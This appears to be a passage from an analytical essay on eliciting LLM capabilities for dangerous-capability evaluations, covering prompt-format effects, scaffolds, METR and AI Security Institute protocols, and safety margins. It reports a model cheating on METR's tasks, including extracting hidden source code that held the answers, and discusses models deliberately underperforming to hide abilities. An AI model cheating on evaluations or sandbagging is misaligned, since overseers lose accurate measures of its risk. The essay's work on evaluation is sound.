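Sclar and colleagues tested whether any one feature of a format predicts accuracy by itself. They ran LLaMA-2-7B on 31 tasks, with 500 random formats per task and 250 questions per format, then grouped the formats by one feature at a time. They counted two options for a feature, such as a colon and a dash, as at least weakly different if the middle halves of their accuracy distributions didn't overlap.

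At least two separators differed in this way on 43% of the tasks, and at least two numbering styles, such as letters and Roman numerals, did on 45%. The figure was 3% for capital letters and zero for the brackets around option labels. Yet in one of their examples, changing only the capitals in a format raised accuracy from 61% to 71%. Capitals can therefore matter a lot in one format without having a consistent effect across formats, as one would expect if features interact. However, the overlap test is strict, and would miss a 3-point drop in every format's score caused by capitals if the other features moved scores by much more.

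Sclar and colleagues also tested sequences of three formats, each made by a single edit to the one before. If accuracy changed smoothly, it should often rise twice or fall twice. It did so in 32.4% of the sequences for multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% for the others, close to the one third expected from three unrelated scores. They conclude that improving a format by small steps is unlikely to work well.

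This is weaker evidence against additivity than it looks. Even if every feature had a fixed effect, edits to two different features would move accuracy in the same direction only about half the time. Measurement noise lowers that share further, since accuracy will seem to rise and then fall if the middle format scores high by chance on its 250 questions. The result counts against large, consistent effects, but noise could hide small additive ones.

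Additivity fails more clearly in the task where removing two colons raised accuracy from 4% to 83% when scored by ranking the options. When the written answer had to begin with the correct label, removing the same colons lowered accuracy from 61% to 33%. No change of scale can remove this reversal, so the effect of the colons can be stated only for a particular scoring rule.

### Factorial experiments

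A factorial experiment tests every combination of the changes. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) combined three output formats (free text, JSON and XML), three personas and three levels of urgency. The most urgent prompts described a production outage and threatened job losses. Five OpenAI models each wrote code for 164 programming problems under all 27 combinations. For combinations that changed all three, Jadhav and colleagues added the separate effects in points and compared the sum with the actual score.

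GPT-4o-mini fell short of the prediction in all eight of these combinations, by 7.6 points on average. The largest gap came from combining JSON, an expert persona and moderate urgency:

| Prompt for GPT-4o-mini | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 73.8% |
| Prediction from the separate effects | 85.4% |
| All three changes together | 73.2% |

The combined prompt solved only one problem fewer than the bare prompt, although Jadhav and colleagues describe the 12.2-point gap as degradation. JSON and urgency each raised the score when used alone, but these gains did not add up when the two were combined. The same is true of most of their results. Six of GPT-4o-mini's eight combinations beat the bare prompt, and none of GPT-4o's scored below it. The gap remains if the effects are added in logits instead of percentage points, because that also predicts a score of about 85%.

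The gains from two changes may not add up if both fix the same fault. If JSON and urgency each help with the same ten problems, using both still gains only ten. The reasoning model o3-mini is an extreme case. It solved 59.8% of the problems with the bare prompt and between 77% and 92% with any change or combination of changes. Jadhav and colleagues left it out of the additive analysis because its separate effects were so large that their sum would reach the 100% limit.

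The bare prompt's score also affects every prediction, because each prediction is the sum of the three single-change scores minus twice the bare score. If the bare score happened to be 3 points too low, all eight predictions would be 6 points too high, which would account for most of GPT-4o-mini's average shortfall. The bare score is near the bottom of that model's range of 70.1% to 84.8%, and each problem was run only once per prompt. The interaction is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

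The interactions also vary between models. For GPT-4o-mini, JSON combinations fell furthest short of the additive prediction. For GPT-4o, XML combinations fell furthest short, by an average of 7.3 points compared with 1.1 for JSON. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, combinations exceeded the prediction by less than 2 points on average. Those two models barely responded to any of the changes, so adding the separate effects could produce only a small error.

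In *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026) tried many more combinations on a single question, "3+2=". They built 8,192 prompts by including or leaving out each of ten solved sums, five of them wrong, and adding at most one of seven short instructions. The score was the probability of "5" as the next token, divided by its probability after the bare question. Adding up the separate effects explained 72% of the variation in this score for Mistral-7B and about 77% for GPT-OSS-20B. Including interactions among the examples raised these figures to at most about 86% and 80%.

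The formula explains three quarters of the variation, but it can give impossible values for particular prompts. For GPT-OSS-20B, it starts at 3.32 and subtracts 3.06 for "Pretend you're a math expert" and 0.75 for the false example "1+3=2". With both, it predicts −0.48, although a ratio of probabilities can't be negative. Once the instruction has brought the score close to zero, the false example can't lower it much further. Lauziere and colleagues tested interactions among the examples but not between examples and instructions, where this problem arises. Among the pairs of false examples that their selection method kept, most lowered the score by less than the sum of their separate effects (11 of 14 for Mistral and 7 of 9 for GPT-OSS).

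Adding up separate effects worked better in *More Is Not Always Better* (2026), which tested all 32 combinations of five AI agent components switched on or off. When the researchers left out one combination at a time and predicted its score from the others, the sum of the five components' separate effects explained 87% of the variation. Adding an interaction for each of the ten pairs of components reduced that to 75%. The paper concludes that the effects are mainly additive. Predicting left-out combinations is a good test, but estimating the larger formula's 16 numbers from 31 scores is imprecise, so that formula could predict badly even if some of the interactions are real.

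### Power-flow calculations

Evaluators might also hope that a correction measured on one model will work for another. Chen, Huang and Sun (2026), in *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation*, asked three models how much power a generator must supply to a small electrical network. The answer comes from repeating a set of calculations until the voltages stop changing. They tried four prompts on 50 cases and then repeated the experiment with similar prompts on 100 new ones. The figures are percentages of answers within 5% of the correct value:

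| Prompt | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 50 cases | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 100 cases | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 50 cases | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain description | 54 | 18 | 38 | 37 |
| Description and one solved example | 40 | 39 | 38 | 38 |
| Written procedure | 16 | 53 | 38 | 37 |
| JSON | 22 | 24 | 38 | 38 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, never got above 2%.

In the first experiment, the solved example raised Gemini's average error from 0.257 to 0.445 and lowered Claude's from 0.772 to 0.672. (The paper gives these errors in megawatts, but the unit is more likely 100 megawatts. The answers run to hundreds of megawatts, so errors this small would put nearly all of them within 1%.) Because the example helped one model and harmed the other, Chen and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism explains both effects. However, both effects changed direction in the repeat, where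 the example lowered Gemini's error from 0.700 to 0.417 and raised Claude's from 0.524 to 0.623. The study is therefore poor evidence that either model responds to a solved example in a particular way. Each case was run only once, but chance probably doesn't explain Gemini's fall from 54% to 18% with the plain description. The prompts or the cases probably differed between the experiments in some way that mattered.

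Chen and colleagues also suggest that format matters mainly for models of middling ability, which can do the task but not reliably. This would follow if a change of format shifted every model's score by the same number of logits. Losing one logit lowers a score of 50% by 23 points, a score of 95% by about 7 and a score of 2% by only 1. A larger effect on middling models therefore doesn't show that they respond differently to format. Which model is most sensitive to format also depends on the measure. Gemini was the most sensitive by the ratio of its worst average error to its best (3.1, against 1.6 for GPT-3.5), but GPT-3.5 was the most sensitive by the difference between them.

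Claude doesn't fit this explanation, since it scored close to 40% and barely responded to format. A mix of questions it nearly always gets right and questions it never does could produce a score of 38%, and a format that adds or removes one logit would hardly change its results on either kind. With the written procedure, Claude's answers were more than 20% off in all 21 of the 50 cases that asked about reactive power.

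*LEVANTE-bench* (2026), which compares models with children on cognitive tests, reports a larger reversal. The same expert prompt raised accuracy on visual pattern puzzles by 12.7 points for an 8-billion-parameter model and lowered it by 20.3 points for a 2-billion-parameter model from the same family. An evaluator who used the larger model's result to correct the smaller model's score would adjust it in the wrong direction.

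### Additions that change the measurement

Worked examples, a natural addition to a prompt, can break the equivalence assumption because they do several things at once. *When Context Sticks* (2026) notes that replacing the correct labels in examples with random ones often lowers accuracy only slightly, which suggests that examples help partly by showing which labels are allowed and how to lay out the answer. The first example might therefore add 20 points by fixing the format, and the next three might add almost nothing. If so, the slope of a line through the first two scores would measure how quickly the model learns the layout.

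Examples also lengthen the prompt. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) attributes Llama 3.3 70B's trouble following the required output format to this extra length. A few examples may therefore remove suppression by format, but many may bring it back, in which case the slope changes sign.

Even when examples only ever help, their effect may not be linear. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models how examples in the prompt and direct changes to a model's internal activity jointly move it towards a behaviour, such as adopting a persona:

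log odds of the behaviour = starting value + a × steering strength + γ × N^(1 − α)

N is the number of examples, and a, γ and α are fitted to the data. The paper reports that this formula predicts the joint effects well. It is additive, because it sums the steering term and the examples term, but it isn't linear in the number of examples. If α were 0.5, sixteen examples would have only twice the effect of four. Evaluators should therefore test additivity and linearity separately.

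Hints are an even worse choice. *Too Big to Fool* (Samsami, Richter and colleagues, 2024) tested a smaller and a larger model from each of four open families on nine benchmarks, with a hint such as "(hint: the correct answer is A)" at the end of a multiple-choice question. All the models came close to a perfect score when the hints were correct. Wrong hints lowered every model's accuracy, but the larger model in each family lost a smaller share of its original score.

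Correct hints add little where a model already does well. If hints bring every model to about 100%, one that starts at 60% gains 40 points and one that starts at 90% gains 10. The chemist's formula divides the starting score by the gain per unit added. If giving the answer to every question counts as one unit, the formula gives the first model 1.5 units of capability (0.60 / 0.40) and the second 9 (0.90 / 0.10), although the maximum should be one. The gain measures how many answers the model was missing, whether the prompt hid them or the model never knew them.

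Samsami and colleagues think larger models resist wrong hints because they are better at checking them against what they know. When told to choose a wrong answer, the larger model obeyed more often in every family except Gemma, which shows that larger models don't simply ignore the prompt. But part of the difference in resistance could come from measuring scores in percentages. If a wrong hint lowered every model's score by one logit, a model at 60% would fall to 36% and lose 41% of its score, while a model at 80% would fall to 60%, losing fewer points and only 26% of its score. Comparing the models in logits, or only on questions that both get right without a hint, would test the explanation better.

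### Question effects and interactions

A regression can estimate an interaction instead of assuming that there isn't one. For the two-by-two example, the formula is

logit P(correct) = question effect + format effect + context effect + interaction

The interaction term applies only when the rigid format and the added context are both present. PromptEval's formula has no term for a prompt that helps on some questions and hurts on others. In a *mixed model*, researchers treat the questions as a sample from a larger set and estimate how much their difficulty varies. This approach avoids the false interaction that came from converting the averages to logits.

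A recent dispute about arithmetic shows what such a model can do. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) took 100 GSM8K problems, made 50 variants of each with new names and numbers, and tested 25 models. Most scored lower on the variants, which the paper presented as a sign that language models don't really reason. Its significance test treated the score on the 100 original problems as exact. The paper acknowledges in its appendix that the results would not be significant under the test critics proposed, which allows for uncertainty in both sets.

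Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models and fitted a mixed model to each:

logit P(correct) = intercept + variant effect + question effect

An original problem and its 50 variants share one question effect because they have the same structure. The uncertainty estimates come from refitting the statistical model 2,000 times, each time on a random draw, with repeats, from the 100 groups of problems. Under the original prompt format, the score changed significantly for 8 of the 20 language models. A standard approximation had given significant changes for two more, but the fit for one of those two had failed.

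They also noticed that the variants tend to contain larger numbers. When they controlled for the total digits in each problem, the variant effect was no longer significant for four of the eight models. For those four, harder arithmetic may explain some or all of the drop.

They then tried four other prompt formats on the eight models, and five models showed no significant change under any of the four. Długosz and colleagues infer different weaknesses from these patterns, such as reliance on learnt phrasing or trouble keeping track of quantities. These inferences go further than the analysis allows, because they fitted each format separately. An effect can be significant under one format (p = 0.04) and not under another (p = 0.08) while being almost the same size in both. To show that the format changes the variant effect, they would need to fit the formats together with an interaction between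 format and variant. A non-significant result from 100 groups of problems also doesn't show that a model is unaffected. Their criticism of the broad claim about reasoning is stronger than their account of individual models.

*Legal RAG Bench* (2026) includes the kind of interaction term missing here. It tests systems in which one model finds legal documents and another uses them to write an answer. Its regression includes an effect for each question and an interaction for each pairing of the two models. It detected interactions on only one of its three measures, whether the documents supported the answer. Evaluators therefore have to check additivity separately for each measure.

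The design of the experiment determines whether an interaction can be estimated. *Brittlebench* (2026) treats the altered versions of each question as belonging to that question alone. This design can measure how much scores vary between versions, but it can't separate a prompt's general effect from its effect on a particular question. Separating them requires using the same prompts on every question. Testing more questions and prompts reduces the uncertainty that comes from sampling them, but the result still depends on fixed choices such as the scoring method, as *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out. The paper recommends trying several alternatives and reporting how the result changes.

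### Ranges and bounds

A correction can still be useful if the evaluator tests it over the range where she plans to use it. She could plant facts of varying difficulty, combine some of them into two-step questions, and measure recovery at different context lengths. She could then predict scores for a few combinations she left out, as *More Is Not Always Better* did, and use the correction only if the predictions are close enough for her purpose. If she tested contexts of up to 10,000 tokens, she has no basis for correcting a score at 50,000.

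She doesn't need to assume additivity to measure a combination she can run. In the two-by-two example, the rigid format and the added context together lower the score from 90% to 40%, so they hide 50 points relative to the clean prompt. She needs an additive model only to divide those 50 points between the format and the context, or to predict a combination she hasn't tried. There is no unique way to divide them, because the format lowers the score by 10 points if it is added first and by 30 if it is added after the context. She should report both figures.

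When recovery varies between questions, a range describes the result better than one corrected score. In the earlier example with planted facts, the model scored 47.5% and retrieved 30% of the answers, and a recovery of 0.60 gave a corrected score of 62.5%. Suppose the evaluator finds that recovery is 0.70 for easy planted facts and 0.45 for hard ones. If recovery for the ordinary questions lies between these values, the model has learned between 43% and 67% of the answers and would score between 57% and 75% if the prompt hid nothing. The prompt therefore lowers the score by 10 to 28 points, before allowing for sampling error.

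## How evaluators handle the gap in practice

Suppose a developer must tighten its security if the model reaches 70% on the test in the last example. The model scored 47.5%, but the planted facts suggest that it would score between 57% and 75% if the prompt hid none of its ability. The evaluator has to accept the low score, put more work into improving the prompt, or treat the model as if it had reached 70%.

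Underestimating a model matters more when its score is compared with a fixed threshold than when models are ranked on a leaderboard. If a weak prompt lowers every model's score by 10 points, the ranking stays the same. But a model that could score 75% would score 65% and appear to be safely below a 70% threshold.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how developers use tests for dangerous abilities. Developers list the ways a model could cause harm, design tasks that stand in for dangerous tasks, and try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer delays release or further training until it has dealt with the risk. If the model fails, the developer assumes it lacks the dangerous ability, which is reasonable only if the evaluators tried hard enough to get the model to succeed.

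Sampling error is easier to handle than weak elicitation. Under METR's 2024 example protocol, if the 95% interval includes the threshold, evaluators either rerun all the tasks until it doesn't, correcting for early stopping, or treat the model as above the threshold. But weak elicitation lowers the score on every run, so rerunning the tasks can produce a narrow interval that lies entirely below what the model can do. METR judges elicitation by whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the score.

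### The AI Security Institute's protocol

The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises the checklist its researchers follow. They establish a baseline, decide what kind of analysis to do, and run a pilot study. They then try different ways to elicit the ability. They may prompt the model to plan or to break the task into parts, give it tools such as a command line, or generate several answers and choose the best. They may also put the model in an agent scaffold or have several copies criticise each other. Along the way, they fix glaring failures and check that the model uses its tools properly. They report their results in a common format, including techniques that didn't help, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

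The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), written by a group of governments that includes the UK, explains how to keep development and test questions apart. It refers evaluators to the Institute's protocol for more detail and suggests these sizes as a starting point:

| Set | Size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2 to 5 questions | Trying things by hand and reading the replies |
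| Tuning | 70–80% of the questions | Choosing prompts and settings |
| Evaluation | 20–30% of the questions | The final score only |

No question may appear in more than one set, and evaluators shouldn't look at the evaluation set while tuning. This avoids the bias from reporting the best prompt's score on the questions used to choose it.

On a small benchmark, setting aside questions for tuning leaves few for the final score. An evaluator with 200 questions might keep only 50 for scoring, which is too few for many threshold decisions. The Network adds that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more than its percentage, so evaluators with a large benchmark can tune on a much smaller share of it.

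The Network also wants evaluators to record each change they made, why they made it and how it affected the results, along with the settings they discarded. The report should give the reasoning effort, the number of attempts, whether safeguards were on, and which company served the model, because providers can run the same model with different context lengths or numerical precision. To detect faults in how the model is served, the Network recommends checking that results on the exploratory set roughly match published scores. This check can reveal only large faults because the set has so few questions. A correctly served model with 80% accuracy would still get three or fewer of five questions right about a quarter of the time.

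How much effort evaluators should put into elicitation depends on who might misuse the model. The AI Security Institute notes that malicious actors differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and their computing power. A government agency could build a system of cooperating agents, while an amateur might try a few prompts. The same model can therefore have a different latent capability for each actor, and an evaluator should state whose skills and resources she is imitating.

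### METR's guidance since 2024

METR (2024) published guidelines that sort failures by whether more elicitation would fix them. A *spurious* failure has an easy fix that works on nearly all tasks, such as repairing agent software that cuts off the instructions. A *real* failure has no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. A *tradeoff* has an easy fix for one task that may cause problems on others. For example, an agent may run out of tokens because it checks every step very carefully, but telling it to check less could cause mistakes on other tasks.

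Evaluators first try to fix all these failures on development tasks. On the test tasks, they repair only the spurious failures and leave the real ones. They can also repair tradeoffs on the test tasks, or make a reasonable attempt to fix them on the development tasks and accept the failures that remain. They reason that anyone who put moderate effort into using the model would soon get past a spurious failure, so counting it against the model would understate the risk.

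METR allows evaluators to count the run as a success, but this can overstate the model's ability. If a model refuses at the first of ten steps, nobody knows whether it could have done the other nine. METR also allows them to fix the problem and run the task again, which gives better evidence.

A third party can check the sorting by reading the transcripts of failed runs. The evaluators also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically and that any safety margin is large enough. METR suggested testing the whole procedure on a password-locked model, but it had not yet run a full evaluation this way and called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

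METR still checks whether its elicitation is good enough. In February, METR (2026) compared its general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own models. It measured each model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code did better than METR's scaffold in 50.7% of random resamples of the data, about what two equally good scaffolds would produce. With GPT-5, Codex did better in only 14.5%, though this difference wasn't statistically significant either. Giving Claude Code 32 million tokens instead of 8 million barely changed its result. Some answers had failed only because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored them.

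This is reasonable evidence that METR wasn't missing a large, easily available improvement, but it doesn't rule out moderate ones. METR tested Codex with GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, the model built for it. METR doubted that switching models would more than double the time horizon, but a doubling could still put a model over a threshold.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* also reports small score differences between scaffolds. It tested two models in three scaffolds each on 50 programming tasks, and each model's pass rate varied by at most 8 points, or four tasks. The tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40, so a scaffold that doesn't lower scores under a large token budget could hide much of what a model can do under a small one.

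METR's current advice also addresses questions that a test score can't settle. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* covers how to analyse a developer's internal incidents, whether its agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up the growth of capabilities.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

In other cases, the software around a model has made a large difference. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two sets of scores for one model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends partly on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

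ARC Prize ran the model in two harnesses, another word for scaffolds. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, which OpenAI calls compaction. These are the scores, in percent, on games that ARC Prize doesn't publish:

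| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |

The usual comparison, 62.7% against 99.9%, uses the best score from each column, and those two scores come from different levels of effort. At the same level of effort, the gap is between 36 and 81 points.

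OpenAI had already argued, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that ARC Prize's harness hid what OpenAI's models could do. According to OpenAI, the harness discarded the private reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and brief notes, but the harness dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores. It also changed both settings at once, so these figures don't show how much each contributed.

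Whether the adapter removes suppression or adds help depends on what the test is meant to measure. ARC Prize wants to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and it believes a future AGI (an AI with human-like general ability) should be able to solve the games under those conditions. In such a test, deciding what to write down is part of the task, and software that preserves everything useful does some of that task for the model.

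Most of the gap looks like suppression if the question is whether Astra can work out unfamiliar games. The adapter preserves the model's earlier thinking but gives it no information about the rules. The adapter alone also doesn't seem to be enough for a model to succeed, since Sol reached only 38.3% with the same two features, although OpenAI ran that test itself and on different games. The adapter runs also cost less at every level of effort, about $17,000 instead of $26,000 at the maximum, so a larger budget doesn't explain Astra's higher scores.

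In the Standard column, Astra scored 17.5% with a little reasoning and 35.2% with none. Perhaps the model put more of its thinking into the notes, which the harness kept, when reasoning was off. Evaluators could find out by testing retained reasoning and compaction separately, several times each.

ARC Prize now plans to report both the adapter and Standard harness scores, clearly labeled. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how, without such labels, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% in the adapter with Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

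### GPT-5.6 Sol and cheating

A model can also get credit for tasks it didn't really do. In June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts:

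| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. A cheating attempt doesn't show whether Sol could have solved the task honestly, so counting it as either a failure or a success assumes an answer. Leaving cheating attempts out removes all the data from several of the long tasks that are most useful for estimating a long time horizon, which is why that estimate has such a wide interval.

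METR believes the wording of the scaffold's prompts and the task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. If so, clearer instructions might turn some cheating attempts into honest successes or failures. A better approach would be to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks, as METR's 2024 guidelines recommend for bugs in a task.

METR still had to judge whether Sol was dangerous. It concluded that Sol wasn't significantly beyond other leading models in software and research tasks and didn't reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based both conclusions on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusions may well be right, but METR didn't produce most of the evidence for them.

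### System cards and outside access

Developers publish their own judgements in *system cards*, the safety reports that accompany new models. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI treats all three models in the family as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and states that none reaches "High" in AI self-improvement. Better prompts could only reveal more ability, so they could overturn the claim that a model falls short of High but not a decision to treat it as High. A claim that a model falls short therefore needs evidence about how hard the developer tried to draw out its abilities. METR's conclusion gives only limited support because it concerns Critical, the level above High.

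*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* objects that, in earlier reports, companies sometimes tested models without crucial tools, or let them fail by giving up early or formatting an answer wrongly. It also says Anthropic didn't clearly explain why it ruled out dangerous cyber capabilities. For one set of network challenges, Anthropic reported only that Claude Opus 4 generally did better than an earlier model, which doesn't show how close Opus 4 came to a dangerous level.

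A developer can show that its elicitation was reasonable without publishing its scaffold. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* suggests running the same model in the strongest relevant open-source scaffold, or running the developer's scaffold on a public benchmark that already has baseline results. These comparisons can expose a poor scaffold but can't rule out a better one.

Outside evaluators need more than the public version of a model to check for hidden abilities. For Sol, METR received API access to the final model and a "railfree" version without safeguards, along with the model's raw chain of thought and a guide to setting up Codex. Removing the safeguards lets evaluators tell whether a model refused a task or couldn't do it, and the raw chain of thought can show why it failed or whether it cheated. The listed access doesn't include fine-tuning, which earlier studies found was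 the most reliable way to recover deliberately hidden abilities when enough good data was available.

Access can also come with conditions. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, and that it had an informal understanding that the review would cover only confidential information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk based on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

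Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had agreed to wider access for a separate exercise, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They shared their most capable internal models, raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. OpenAI later updated some of its questionnaire answers from that exercise for the Sol evaluation.

### Justifying the assumption or adding a margin

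Barnett and Thiergart argue that adequate elicitation is an assumption that developers should have to declare and justify. Under their proposal, developers would publish the assumptions behind their safety claims, and independent experts would review the justifications. If the experts found the justifications inadequate, regulators could stop development even if no test had shown the model to be dangerous.

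They think developers may be able to justify the assumption for misuse, because evaluators need only elicit more capability than malicious users could. A developer can arrange this by giving evaluators fine-tuning access and a model without safety training, while the public gets a monitored API. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes this idea as a substitution, in which the evaluator stands in for a user and must be at least as dangerous as that user.

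The assumption is much harder to justify for a model that might cause harm on its own, and Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to do it. Evaluators have to get close to the model's true limit, and they could fail because the model deliberately underperforms or because they don't know the right technique.

A simpler response is to add a safety margin. METR's 2024 protocol adjusts the measured score for the improvement that further elicitation might bring, then compares the result with the threshold. If a model scores 30% and the margin is 8 points, the adjusted score is 38%, so the model passes if the threshold is 40%. Evaluators only have to estimate how much the techniques they missed might add to the score, not find every one. A margin is also easy to set in advance, which makes it harder for a developer to explain away an unwelcome result.

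It is hard to know how large a margin to add to a model's score to allow for the gap. METR (2024) tried to estimate this using 195 tasks for AI agents. OpenAI's additional training raised GPT-4's score from about 5% for the base version to 30%. METR then added better tools and had the model propose eight actions at each step, with a second model choosing among them. This raised the score to 38%, a gain that wasn't statistically significant. An evaluator would therefore need a margin of over 30 points when testing the base model, but might need only 8 when testing the trained one.

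METR says these gains could be too large because it chose tasks on which it expected agents like these to show differences, and spent only a day or two on prompting the base model. The gains could also be too small, because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's API, and because the tasks weren't especially dangerous, so OpenAI may already have trained the model on similar work.

The choice between percentage points and logits also matters when setting a margin. A rise from 30% to 38% is 0.36 logits, but for a model at 5%, 0.36 logits would add only 2 points, a quarter of an 8-point margin. For Astra in the Standard harness, 8 points would have been far too small, since a change of memory settings added at least 36 points.

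A very cautious margin avoids that mistake but may stop being useful. In 2024, METR considered a model with a time horizon below one hour unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe, even after a fourfold increase in scale. METR's lowest estimate of Sol's time horizon is 11.3 hours. METR calculated the two horizons differently, but the gap is so wide that evaluators almost certainly can't use the one-hour limit to clear a current leading model.

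A margin is an assumption about what the evaluators missed, so Barnett and Thiergart's demand for justification applies to it too. METR proposed checking margins afterwards by asking another team to improve the score and by comparing later performance with the projection. These checks would gradually build a record of how large margins need to be. In discussing forecasts of future models, however, Barnett and Thiergart warn that models may become dangerous before there have been enough generations to build such a record.
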